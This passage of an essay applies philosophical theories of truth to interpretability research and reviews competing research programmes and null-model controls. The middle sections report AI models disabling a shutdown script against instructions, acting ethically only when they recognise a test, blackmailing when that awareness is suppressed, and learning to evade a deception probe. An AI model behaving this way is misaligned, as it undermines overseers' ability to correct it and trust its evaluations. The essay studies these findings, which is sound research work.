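Dewey's second verdict is debatable. He counted cooking and engine repair as inquiry, so months of careful trial and error at the company might be enough to warrant the claim. His third verdict will change when somebody finds the awkward reviews, and James's will change if the company starts to sort texts in which the feeling and the recommendation don't match. Peirce's verdict never changes, but nobody at the company can know what it is. Peirce therefore keeps truth separate from justification, whereas Dewey nearly merges them.

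### Success with a map

In *Pragmatism and Realism*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that James was trying to explain the correspondence theory, though many philosophers have read James as opposing it. James accepted the dictionary definition of truth as agreement with reality, and then asked what "agreement" means in practice.

Kitcher develops one of James's examples, about someone leading the way to a building called Memorial Hall. Suppose we take a woman to a part of the neighbourhood she doesn't know, give her a map, and ask her to lead us to the hall. She matches the map's symbols to the streets around her and eventually arrives. We explain her success by saying that the symbols correspond to streets and that the map correctly shows how the streets connect. A researcher whose explanation of a network keeps predicting the effects of new patches can account for her success in the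 same way.

So far this is close to the no-miracles argument. Kitcher's pragmatist addition is that the world does not come already divided into objects and kinds. Geologists and keen walkers might draw the boundary of Manhattan in different places and so give different figures for its area. Both can be right, because each group uses "Manhattan" for a slightly different piece of land. Similarly, one researcher might look for a single sentiment feature and another for separate features for praise, disappointment and contempt, and both could describe the network correctly. This does not make every claim true. Kitcher notes that no way of dividing up the world will include phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things always release.

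### Truth, explanation and research policy

In interpretability, people use "pragmatic" for a theory of truth, a theory of explanation or a research policy. Someone can accept any one of these without the others.

Pragmatists about explanation hold that an explanation's quality depends on who needs it and what for. If a model wrongly rejects a review, a moderator may need only one sentence about how it handles sarcasm, while an engineer who has to fix the fault needs to know which layers and attention heads to change. Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson defended such a view for medical AI in 2022. Angela Potochnik argued in 2017 that scientists often gain understanding from idealisations, assumptions they know to be false, such as that a surface has no friction.

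Joshi and colleagues call an explanation instrumentally adequate if it lets people predict, control or communicate what they need to, and ontologically faithful if it describes what is really there. In their view, much interpretability research implicitly claims faithfulness but demonstrates only adequacy. A pragmatist about explanation can agree with this criticism and be a realist about truth. The moderator's sentence about sarcasm may be the best explanation for her purposes, but its truth can still depend entirely on the network.

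In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argue for a pragmatic research policy, which is a decision about how to spend effort. Their team had previously aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, and the results disappointed them. They do not equate truth with usefulness, and they warn that a finding can be intellectually satisfying without being true. They also think, as a realist would, that networks contain some clear structure that drives their behaviour and a long tail of messy heuristics.

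### How the programme works

A project in this programme starts from a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when someone tests them. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the researchers choose a proxy task on a current one, such as suppressing this behaviour in a model that already shows it. A proxy task is good if success on it would change their minds about whether they had made progress towards the goal.

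They then try the simplest methods first, including prompting, steering, probing and reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and develop new methods only if these fail. Researchers may also begin from curiosity, but after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, they should look for a task that confirms what they found. The team recommends that this confirmation not rest on interpretability concepts alone. For example, showing that steering with a vector made from test-related prompts increases blackmail is stronger evidence than saying that an SAE feature affects the output and seems to represent awareness of being tested.

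The team's study of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much simple methods can achieve. While solving maths problems in a computer terminal, the model learned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when its instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that this apparent self-preservation was confusion, because the model could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. Without examining any activations, the researchers found that it always complied when the prompt stated that shutdown took priority.

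The experiment is good evidence that conflicting instructions caused the behaviour. It does not rule out self-preservation, because a model with a weak preference to keep running might also obey a clear order. The explanation may not extend to other models, because the team reports that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even after the same clarification.

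The most controversial part of the policy is that Google DeepMind's team wants to judge reverse engineering by how much it helps with tasks, not by approximation error, which measures how much of the original network an explanation or a dictionary fails to reproduce. The team reached this view after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. An SAE with no error would have been extremely valuable, but they could not work out what a smaller error would allow anyone to do. A realist may reply that approximation error at least measures closeness to the network, which usefulness on tasks does not. The team would answer that measuring the error is of little help if nobody knows how small it has to be.

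### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The Google DeepMind team's lead example comes from Anthropic, which ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and measured a misalignment rate of 0%. According to the team, the model had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them, so the tests were measuring its awareness of evaluation.

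Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction associated with this awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations during the tests. The misalignment rate rose to roughly 8%. Their best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the researchers repaired a safety test with a very incomplete understanding of the model.

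But we can't interpret the 8% without knowing what the subtracted direction represents, and practical success has not established that. If the subtraction only stops the model from recognising tests, the 8% is how often it would misbehave in these situations if it took them to be real. If the direction also carries something related to misbehaviour, the steering may have caused some of the misbehaviour that the researchers counted. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility and think it unlikely in this case. They also report that several other steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to blackmail anyone, so the measured rate depends on which vector the researchers choose. Comparing the result with random directions would help to rule out general disruption, but not the possibility that the direction mixes evaluation awareness with something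 else.

The example also fits the team's advice less well than it first appears. Lindsey's project began with curiosity about what would happen if someone steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. He finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. Aiming for a higher blackmail rate from the start would have ruined the measurement here, because the researchers could then have selected a direction that simply causes blackmail.

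Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the risks of proxies, citing Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark full of them and miss a model that deceives strategically. The team advises researchers to look for ways a proxy could diverge from the goal, to test on different data, and to change the proxy when it does diverge. They see a similar problem in work they admire, in which researchers searched for a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model. The searchers had access to a data set that included obviously suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

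### Accepting a theory without believing it

A researcher can subtract a direction without believing that it really stands for evaluation awareness. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen based a general view of science, constructive empiricism, on this attitude. He argued that science aims at empirically adequate theories, meaning theories whose implications about observable things and events are all true. On his view, accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and working with it, so a physicist can use electrons in all her calculations and remain agnostic about whether they exist.

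Unlike James, van Fraassen separates truth from usefulness. On his view, the theory of electrons is true only if there are electrons, but we can do science without believing the theory. Joshi and colleagues apply this view, constructive empiricism, to SAEs. A constructive empiricist can use the learned features to predict and control a model without claiming that they are the concepts the model uses.

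It is hard to say what counts as unobservable in a neural network. Van Fraassen calls something observable if a human being could perceive it without instruments in the right circumstances. The moons of Jupiter qualify because an astronaut could see them from close by, but electrons do not. An activation may be unobservable by this standard, since it exists as electrical charge on a chip, but it is also the result of a calculation that a person could in principle do on paper. It seems reasonable to count activations and weights as observable, along with the results of any patching experiment that someone carries out.

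If so, there is little to be agnostic about in the network's causal structure. No one can run every possible patch, but the network is a fixed calculation, so each patch has a definite result even if nobody has run it. We also can't doubt that a direction exists in the way people once doubted that atoms did, because a direction is just a list of numbers.

Nobody can tell from the numbers what the direction stands for, and experiments cannot always settle the question. A constructive empiricist about networks would therefore believe the numbers without taking a position on whether the labels are true.

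This position suits someone who wants to adjust a model's tone. It suits a developer who installs a deception monitor much less well, because she needs the monitor to respond to kinds of deception that nobody has tested. Empirical adequacy covers future observations as well as past ones, so she has to believe a great deal about how the monitor will behave, even if she refuses to believe the label. Kitcher goes further and denies that the distinction between observable and unobservable things matters. He argues that everyday reasoning from success to approximate truth works the same way for both.

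### Useful falsehoods

James's critics often point out that some falsehoods are useful and some truths are useless. For example, sailors navigated successfully for centuries by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth. It may also be true that one neuron had an activation of 0.31 on a particular prompt, although nobody will ever use that fact.

James's qualification about the long run rules out comforting beliefs that later experience contradicts, but it doesn't rule out the sphere of stars, which still works for navigation. Kitcher offers a better reply by separating two kinds of success. Cultural success is popularity, which tunes and fashions have, and which an account of a network might gain because its diagrams are attractive. World-adjusting success means reaching goals that were previously out of reach, as when geneticists use their maps to produce bacteria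 that make drug ingredients. Only world-adjusting success is evidence that a representation is accurate.

The sphere of stars has world-adjusting success too, so a defender of Kitcher's view has to ask which correspondences explain it. Sailors steered by the angles between the stars and the times the stars rose. They had these right, and their success did not require the sphere to exist. This explanation resembles Worrall's defence of Fresnel and has the same drawback. It also makes usefulness a sign of truth, and no longer what truth consists in.

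Peirce's standard avoids the problem from the start, because belief in the sphere did not survive inquiry. But it is no easier to apply than the realist's, since nobody today knows what investigators would conclude after unlimited inquiry into layer 12.

### Ruling out rival explanations

Joshi and colleagues object to pragmatism as a research policy. They argue that success on a proxy task supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out other internal explanations under which the method would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal.

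We can put numbers on this with the lie detector. Suppose it reads a direction that tracks either the intention to deceive (hypothesis A) or explicit admissions of lying (hypothesis B), and that we think these equally likely. On a benchmark where every liar admits it, the detector has a 95% chance of scoring well under either hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds we started with by the ratio of these chances:

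odds of A to B after the test = (1/1) × (0.95/0.95) = 1

An excellent score therefore doesn't help us tell which hypothesis is right. Suppose we also test the detector on lies without admissions, where it has a 90% chance of scoring well under A and 5% under B. If it does well, the odds in favor of A become 0.90/0.05, or 18 to 1, and the probability of A rises to about 95%.

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind could accept nearly all of this, since they also want proxy tasks where success would change a researcher's mind. The two groups still disagree about how to find rival explanations. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify in advance which internal accounts the evidence cannot separate and what assumptions they are making. Nanda and colleagues rely more on trying different tasks and attacking their own results, which catches only the rivals that somebody thinks of. A formal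 guarantee covers a whole class of rivals, but only if its assumptions hold, and these may be hard to check in a large language model.

The objection does not require researchers to find the one correct account of the network, because a pragmatist need not choose between two internal accounts that would both lead to success at the real goal. Joshi and colleagues themselves suggest that different tasks need different amounts of detail. Someone who wants to sort texts into two classes can tolerate any reversible linear mixing of the features, because a linear classifier can compensate for it. Steering needs more detail, since a group of related concepts has to stay separate from the others. To edit a single piece of knowledge, a researcher has to isolate the individual features.

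### The case for full understanding

A few days after the Google DeepMind team announced its change of direction, Leo Gao defended the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI's interpretability team. He argues that full understanding would help most when competing hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model may be scheming. He compares behavioural tests to debugging a program with print statements, which each reveal a little but can give a misleading overall picture. With a debugger, the programmer can look at the program's state directly, and she often discovers false assumptions she hadn't noticed making.

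He also argues that advanced AI will probably be very different from current models, and that a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. People who understand why it works have a better chance of predicting which changes will break it.

Gao also wants measurable progress, but he measures it inside the network. One of his tests replaces a model's real activations with activations simulated from a written explanation, and checks whether the model still performs as well. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest existing tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

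As evidence of progress, Gao points to a well-known circuit from 2022 for a simple task, working out which person in a sentence receives something. That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did this in new models trained to be easy to interpret, so the comparison is uneven, as Gao acknowledges. The result shows that researchers can build small models that are much easier to explain. Gao expects that his team could extend the technique to the models people use, but the result does not show this yet.

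One commenter on Gao's post replied that full understanding is unattainable because a large model absorbs much of the detail of the world, more than any person can hold in mind. Answering even a single question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. If ambitious researchers settle for strong but fallible arguments, it is unclear how their goal differs from the pragmatic one.

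Another commenter defended Gao by pointing to a limit of pragmatic methods. If developers train a model against a signal such as a deception probe, the model may learn to avoid the signal while still deceiving. Researchers who understood the mechanism causing the deception might be able to correct it.

A critic of the Google DeepMind programme objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries and want part of the field to continue it. But they claim that too many researchers already choose it, because they enjoy it.

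Gao and the Google DeepMind team therefore disagree mainly about what will be useful for future AI systems. He expects a faithful account of a small model to remain useful as systems change, while they expect more from methods that have proved useful on the largest current models. They could compare the two approaches on each new generation of models, but they wouldn't have results for the systems that worry them most until those systems already existed.

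## The coherence view: a true claim fits with the rest

A researcher who tests a claim as a pragmatist does, by relying on it and watching what happens, needs other beliefs to interpret the result. She may need to believe that her code changed the right layer, that her test reviews are typical, and that a certain change in the output means a friendlier reply. Coherentists hold that we only check beliefs against other beliefs. According to the classical coherence theory, a belief's truth also consists in how well it fits with the others.

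The coherence view concerns the beliefs of the people who study the network. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard instead covers whether a model's own "beliefs" fit together.

### Comparing statements with statements

Otto Neurath (1882–1945) belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to make philosophy more scientific. He held that we can compare a statement only with other statements, never with reality. In his best-known image, we are sailors who have to rebuild our ship at sea because we can never put it in dry dock. When a new statement conflicts with the ones we accept, we can reject it or change some of the others. He thought we could reject even simple records of observations, which some members of the Circle hoped to use as a foundation for science.

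Neurath would apply this view even to neural networks, where a researcher can read any activation directly. If her log records an activation of 0.31 for one neuron on one prompt, he would count the entry as one more statement. To accept it, she has to believe that her code recorded the right layer and that the software split the prompt into tokens as she expected. Programmers sometimes record the wrong layer, and they usually find out because the numbers don't fit with something else they believe. She also has to interpret the 0.31 before she can learn anything about sentiment from it.

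The American philosopher Brand Blanshard argued in *The Nature of Thought* (1939) that truth is coherence. Coherence is our test of truth, he reasoned, and it could not be the test if truth were something else, such as a match with the facts, because a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might fail to match them. Nicholas Rescher replied in 1973 that this argument works only if the test is infallible. A rash, for example, can be a good sign of measles even though having measles is not the same thing as having a rash.

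*The Coherence Theory of Truth*, James O. Young's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines the theory as the view that a proposition's truth consists in its coherence with some specified set of propositions. Consistency is too weak a relation, since "Layer 12 represents sentiment" is consistent with "the Moon has no atmosphere" even though neither supports the other. A more plausible relation is mutual explanatory support. Coherentists also disagree about whether the set contains what people believe now, what people like us would believe at the limit of inquiry, or what an omniscient being would believe.

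### Checking a label

Suppose a researcher wants to check the label "positive sentiment" on an SAE entry. She compares the entry with a probe, but she trained the probe on reviews labelled by people who had to decide whether sarcastic praise counts as positive. She steers with the entry and finds that the model's continuations become warmer, but a person or another model has to judge their warmth. She may also appeal to a theory of training in which tracking sentiment helps a model predict reviews, but the evidence for that theory includes interpretations of other networks.

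Now suppose the entry agrees with the probe on 92% of fresh reviews, but steering with it changes nothing. The label might be wrong, the model might store sentiment there without using it, she might have steered too weakly, or her code might have a bug. She can't tell which from this result alone. She will probably choose the explanation that changes her other beliefs least and then test it. For example, if the steering code has a bug, it should also have spoiled yesterday's experiment. Researchers seem to work this way, whether or not truth consists in coherence.

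### Too many systems, and too few

The standard objection is that many incompatible systems are coherent. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, this is called the Bishop Stubbs objection, after an example in Bertrand Russell's *Philosophical Essays*. William Stubbs was a Victorian bishop who died of natural causes, but we could invent a consistent history in which he was hanged for murder. Similarly, someone could maintain a false claim about what layer 12 represents by dismissing every contrary experiment as a bug.

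Coherentists reply that a true claim must fit with the beliefs people actually hold, or would hold after further inquiry, and not just with any consistent story. Nobody believes the star-sign system. A critic can then ask what makes it true that people hold one system and not the other. If the answer is a fact about people, at least one claim is true because it matches the facts. If the answer is coherence again, the star-sign system can include the statement that everybody believes it. The coherentist can reply that she judges both systems from within her own, since nobody has a neutral position. But a believer in the star-sign system could say the same, so this reply does little to show that he is wrong.

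Another objection is that some truths may not fit with anything we believe. Suppose a laboratory deletes a model and all its weights and logs. On a certain prompt, one of its neurons either had an activation above 0.31 or did not, but nothing anyone believes favours either answer. A coherentist who defines truth as coherence with the beliefs of an omniscient being can say that one answer is true. But that being's belief about the neuron surely depends on what the neuron did, so this reply relies on correspondence.

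According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a coherentist who defines truth as coherence with the beliefs of actual people has to give up the principles that every proposition is either true or false and that a proposition can be true even if nobody can know it. Giving these up is hard to accept for the neuron, because the deleted weights and the prompt determined its activation. It is easier to accept for labels, because if "sentiment" and "recommendation" fitted every possible experiment on a direction equally well, we might doubt that any further fact made one label right.

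*The Myth of the Coherence Theory of Truth* complains that philosophers dismiss the theory too glibly and often ignore someone just for being labelled a "coherence theorist". The objections do not refute every version of the theory, but they show that its defenders must give up something most people believe about neurons and bishops.

### Whether interventions provide an outside check

A researcher who patches an activation doesn't choose the output. The star-sign theorist predicts that swapping activations between a Leo's review and an Aries's review will change the model's guess about the reviewer's birthday. If the guess stays the same, he can blame a bug in the code, but he will need another excuse when the next prediction fails, and the excuses will soon conflict with what he believes about the same code in other experiments.

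Neurath could still say that the result of an intervention enters the system as a statement, which we can reject. Someone also has to judge whether the new output is hostile or friendly. So an intervention does not let us compare a belief with a bare fact. But interventions keep giving us new beliefs that nobody chose, whereas an invented history of Bishop Stubbs does not.

In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), Laurence BonJour similarly held that a coherent system justifies our beliefs about the world only if it gives weight to beliefs that come to us involuntarily in observation. But he offered this as a theory of justification and kept the correspondence theory of truth. This combination suits research on networks better than the classical coherence theory of truth does. Results that researchers don't choose deserve weight because they depend on the network. A coherentist about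 truth can note that researchers give these results weight, but cannot easily explain why they should.

### The explanatory virtues framework

If coherence is only evidence of truth, researchers need to know which kinds of fit count and how much. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose a framework for choosing between competing explanations of a network. They define an explanatory virtue as a property that reliably indicates truth, and distinguish virtues from the properties that researchers happen to value. They collect their virtues from four accounts of explanation:

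| Account | Virtue | What a virtuous explanation does |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Accuracy | Makes the observed data probable |
| | Precision | Makes narrow, risky predictions |
| | Prior | Is plausible given background theory |
| | Descriptiveness and power | Accounts for data points one by one |
| | Co-explanation and unification | Connects data points with one another |
| Thomas Kuhn's | Consistency | Contains no contradiction |
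| | Simplicity | Uses few entities, a short description or a short program |
| | Fruitfulness | Predicts data the researcher did not have |
| Karl Popper's and David Deutsch's | Falsifiability | Makes predictions that could fail |
| | Hard-to-varyness | Gets worse if someone makes small changes to it |
| Nomological | Nomologicity | Appeals to general laws |

Kuhn's list also included accuracy and scope, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi identify with unification. Falsifiability was already one of their four conditions on a mechanistic explanation. They consider simplicity, hard-to-varyness and fruitfulness the most important virtues for choosing between explanations that meet those conditions.

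Co-explanation is the clearest case of coherence as evidence. For two observations, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and an explanation *E*, it is

log [ P(*x*₁, *x*₂ | *E*) / ( P(*x*₁ | *E*) × P(*x*₂ | *E*) ) ]

Suppose *x*₁ is the success of a sentiment probe at layer 12, and *x*₂ is a fall in accuracy when we ablate the probe's direction. One explanation is that the model stores sentiment at a single layer and uses it from there. We are unsure which layer, so under this explanation *x*₁ and *x*₂ each have a probability of 0.5. The probability of both is 0.45, because we expect both if the layer is 12. Under a rival explanation in which the observations are unrelated, the probability of both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The ratio is 1.8, or about 0.85 bits (log₂ 1.8). If we thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule the single-layer explanation is now 1.8 times as likely as its rival.

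Evidence also supports an explanation more strongly when the explanation predicted it precisely. Accuracy fell by 38 points when Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction. If one explanation had spread its prediction evenly over falls of 35 to 40 points and another over falls of 0 to 50, the result would have favoured the narrower one by 10 to 1. But a fall of 20 points would have refuted the narrower explanation.

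Requiring explanations to be hard to vary is meant to exclude those that people can adjust to fit anything. Deutsch's example is the Greek myth that winter comes when Persephone visits the underworld and her mother Demeter grieves. We could replace the characters or the reason for the grief and predict the same seasons. The tilt of the Earth's axis also explains the seasons, but little in that explanation can be replaced, and it correctly implies that the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere.

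Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *E* hard to vary if no small edit would raise log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*), its log accuracy minus its complexity. Suppose our sentiment account fails on reviews of musicals, so we add an exception for them. If the exception improves the fit by 3 bits but takes 12 bits to state, the total falls by 9 bits and we should leave it out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also report a test from the philosopher Samuel Schindler. An addition is ad hoc if it accounts for data the original explanation got wrong, but neither that explanation nor background theory gives a reason to believe it. The exception for musicals would not be ad hoc if we already had reason to think that song lyrics interfere with the sentiment score.

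Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the framework to compare four interpretability methods. They do not add the virtues into a single score, but their verdicts give a rough order:

- **Clustering** sorts inputs or activations into groups and predicts the model's behaviour from a typical member of each. It simplifies and makes testable predictions, but provides no mechanism.
- **SAEs** do well on accuracy and partly on co-explanation, since one dictionary has to serve for every activation at a layer. They are easy to vary, because some entries hardly affect the model's output and researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary.
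- **Circuits** provide a causal mechanism and testable predictions. Researchers usually study them one at a time, though, so they do badly on unification and have few general laws to appeal to.
- **Compact proofs**, the method of Gross and colleagues, do best, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity and generally need a causal account to give a useful guarantee. Nobody yet knows how to apply them to much larger models.

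These ratings concern what each method rewards. They don't show whether a particular SAE label, or a circuit found by a better-rated method, is correct.

### Simplicity as a sign of truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi mostly assume that the explanatory virtues they list indicate truth, and refer readers to Schindler for the arguments. Accuracy and co-explanation need little defence, since they enter Bayes' rule directly. Simplicity needs more, because the workings of a trained network may not be simple.

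The best general argument for preferring short explanations is that they are less likely to fit by luck. Only 1,024 possible explanations take exactly 10 bits to write down. If a false explanation has a one-in-a-million chance of passing our tests, we should expect about 0.001 false ones of this length to pass. About 1.07 billion explanations take 30 bits, so we should expect about 1,000 false ones to pass. A short explanation that passes is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, although a fluke is still more likely than a true explanation if the prior chance of any 10-bit explanation being true is below 0.1%.

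For a network, that chance depends on what training produces. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argued in their earlier paper that a network which generalises must have compressed its data, and this gives some reason to expect compact structure. But the structure may be compact only in terms nobody has thought of. A shorter explanation can also be wrong. "Add the numbers and take the remainder" is much shorter than the Fourier account of the small transformer that learned modular addition, but it misdescribes the network's method. We can use simplicity to choose between explanations that fit the internals equally well, but it is misleading to use it to make up for a poor fit.

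The result also depends on how we measure simplicity. Suppose one SAE describes an activation with 20 entries from a dictionary of 1,000, and another uses 15 entries from a dictionary of a million. The second description is simpler if we count active entries. But identifying each entry takes about 10 bits in the small dictionary and 20 in the large one, so identifying all the active entries takes about 200 bits in the first case and 300 in the second. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer description length to counting entries, and report that it gives researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size. Description length in turn depends on background theory, since the Fourier account is short only for people who already have a term for Fourier transforms.

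### Chang's operational coherence

The philosopher of science Hasok Chang, in *Pragmatic Realism* (2016), agrees with Neurath that we cannot compare a theory with the world as we compare a drawing with the object it shows. But he thinks that coherence among statements alone leads to circularity and relativism, because the statements could all support one another without any link to reality. He therefore makes coherence a property of activities, and later calls it operational coherence. An activity is coherent if its actions fit together in a way that achieves its aim. Examples range from the simple, such as lighting a match, to the complicated, such as running the satellite navigation system. Chang takes Neurath's ship literally. The sailors' repairs are coherent if they keep it afloat, which depends on the sea as well as on the sailors.

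In the 2016 paper, a statement is true in given circumstances if a coherent activity aimed at knowledge requires people to believe it. To test this, we deny the statement and see whether the activity can still achieve its aims. Physicists can solve Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism while denying that the aether exists, so that activity doesn't make belief in the aether true. But nineteenth-century chemists relied on the statement that carbon forms four bonds when they replaced the four hydrogen atoms of methane with chlorine, one after another. For Chang, the statement's truth consists in such successes, though that truth was limited because the same chemists could not explain carbon monoxide.

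In *Truth* (2022), a chapter of his book *Realism for Realistic People*, Chang gives a more recent definition: a proposition is true to the extent that people can perform operationally coherent activities by relying on it. Under this definition, truth comes in degrees and has many dimensions. Chang applies the definition to what he calls primary truths, which do not derive their truth from other propositions.

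Suppose an engineer wants to alert staff when a customer-service chatbot becomes hostile. For each reply, she computes the score *v·a* on a sentiment direction at layer 12. She then uses 500 labelled conversations to choose the threshold below which the monitor raises an alert. Her activity is coherent if its parts fit together: the labelled conversations resemble the customers' conversations, the threshold suits the scores, and staff can read the alerts in time to step in.

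So far, building and using the monitor requires only the belief that low scores go with hostile replies. By Chang's test, then, the monitor's success doesn't make "this direction tracks sentiment" true. If its builder believed instead that the direction tracks only nice and nasty words, she would probably build the same monitor, choose the same threshold and catch the same replies.

The two beliefs lead to different actions once the chatbot becomes sarcastic, as in "How wonderful that you have finally read the instructions." The engineer will leave the monitor alone if she thinks the direction tracks sentiment, but will add another detector if she thinks it tracks words. Suppose she leaves it alone, and it catches 95% of openly hostile replies but 40% of sarcastic ones. On Chang's view, the sentiment claim is true to a considerable extent for open hostility and much less so for sarcasm. A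 realist would say that the direction tracked either sentiment or words all along, and that the engineer has just found evidence of which.

The revised 2022 definition includes reliance but not need. Under it, both beliefs seem true to some extent, because someone could successfully rely on either while all the hostility is open. The 2016 test supports neither belief.

### Objections to operational coherence

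Critics object that operational coherence is neither sufficient nor necessary for success. Wind can blow out a match that someone struck perfectly, and lightning can light one that nobody struck. Likewise, a server failure could disable a well-designed monitor, and a broken monitor that raises alerts at random could catch a hostile reply. Chang accepts such cases and claims only that a coherent activity succeeds if other things are equal. But he also holds that we can ultimately verify coherence only through success, so it is unclear how an engineer could use coherence as a guide before she knows whether her monitor works.

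One possible repair is to require reliable success and to judge each activity together with the wider practice it belongs to. Our engineer's colleagues also steer the chatbot and test it on negated sentences, and the nice-words belief might be good enough for her monitor but ruin their work. This repair makes the notion more useful but also easier for a realist to accept, because she can treat operational coherence as good evidence that a claim matches the network and keep correspondence as her account of truth.

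Guzmán and Hinrichs (2024), in *Radical Realism*, worry that we set the aims ourselves and then check whether we have met them, so a practice can vindicate itself. They want an account of success that does not depend on human aims. For example, if our engineer defines success as catching the replies in her own test set, she may never discover the sarcastic ones. Chang insists that neither wishful thinking nor agreement between people can produce coherence. That is a good answer to the charge that she could just declare her monitor a success, but it does not show that she chose a good aim.

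Dewulf (2026), in *Chang's Hermeneutic Operational Coherence*, finds the notion of operational coherence ambiguous. On his reading, whether an activity is operationally coherent depends on how the person performing it evaluates it, and Chang is vague about the limits on that evaluation. Without limits, the engineer's satisfaction with her monitor would be enough to make her use of it coherent. Dewulf identifies three safeguards in Chang's work: she must not deceive herself, the coherence must be full, and her success must be causally connected to a reality independent of her mind. He argues that all three conflict with Chang's aim of treating success in science as no different in kind from success in daily life.

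Dewulf suggests that the community and history of a practice could provide the limits instead, although he thinks this would be in tension with Chang's use of truth, reality and progress to defend the authority of science. For the monitor, the community would be the people who build and audit such systems, and the history would be their record of successes and failures. That would stop one engineer from being too easily satisfied, but it would not help if everyone in the field had tested their monitors only on open hostility.

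## Can the tests tell real structure from artefacts?

If people test a monitor only on open hostility, it can pass regardless of what it tracks. Realists, pragmatists and coherentists about truth all learn little from a test that a false claim would have passed just as easily.

Researchers can check whether a test tells real structure from artefacts by running it on a null model, a case where there is nothing to find, such as a network with random weights or a data set with random labels. If the test finds a "sentiment feature" there too, finding one in a trained network is weak evidence that training produced it.

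### Early controls

Saliency maps highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and redrew the maps. A map that shows what the network has learned should become unrecognisable. Some methods passed this test, but others, such as guided backpropagation, still drew a clear outline of the object after the layers nearest the output were randomised. These methods worked much like edge detectors, so their outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of the answer "bird" even if the network can no longer recognise one.

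In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a similar control for probes that predict properties such as a word's part of speech. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising which word has which label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

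Suppose a large probe scores 97% on real parts of speech and 92% on random labels. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 5 points. A smaller probe scores 95% and 70%, so its selectivity is 25 points. The smaller probe is less accurate, but it gives better evidence that the activations hold parts of speech in a form that is easy to read out. The large probe's low selectivity shows that it could have got its other 92 points by memorising, not that it did.

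A selective probe still doesn't show that the network uses the information. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether it does, using a method they called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe to read a property from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and then removed the directions the probe relied on. A new probe could often find some of the information in the remaining directions, so they repeated the procedure until linear probes failed. Then they had BERT predict words from what was left, and compared the effect on its predictions with that of removing the same number of random directions.

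"Amnesic Probing" (Elazar et al., 2021) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's representations and measured the change in performance. It found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much BERT relied on that property. But removing a property also removes whatever correlates with it, so a fall in performance after removing part of speech may come from the loss of something else.

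### Readable features in random networks

An SAE can have tens of thousands of entries, too many to inspect by hand. Researchers usually ask a language model to read the texts on which an entry is active and write a short description. A model then uses the description to predict where else the entry is active. The auto-interpretability score measures how accurate these predictions are.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In some copies they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens at the network's input, and in others they randomised those too. As a control, they fed the trained models new random numbers every time a token appeared, so that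 no token had a consistent embedding.

They scored 100 entries from each SAE. The control scored near chance, but in the largest model the results for the trained and random networks overlapped. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had found that the scores separated the two.

Random networks can have readable features because the text they process already has structure. Suppose an input is *x = Dz*, where *z* is a long list, mostly zeros, that records which words or topics are present, and *D* turns *z* into a shorter list of numbers. A random layer that multiplies *x* by a matrix *W* produces *Wx = (WD)z*. This is still a sum of a few directions, one for each item present, and an SAE can find them. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues also saw signs that random networks make their inputs look sparser.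 They leave open which effect explains the main result.

The features in a random network are therefore not all flukes. One SAE entry from a randomised copy of the largest model was active on the word "tasks". A researcher could correctly claim that the word's presence can be decoded from that layer, but not that the network had learned the feature. Whether a result counts as an artefact depends on which claim the researcher makes.

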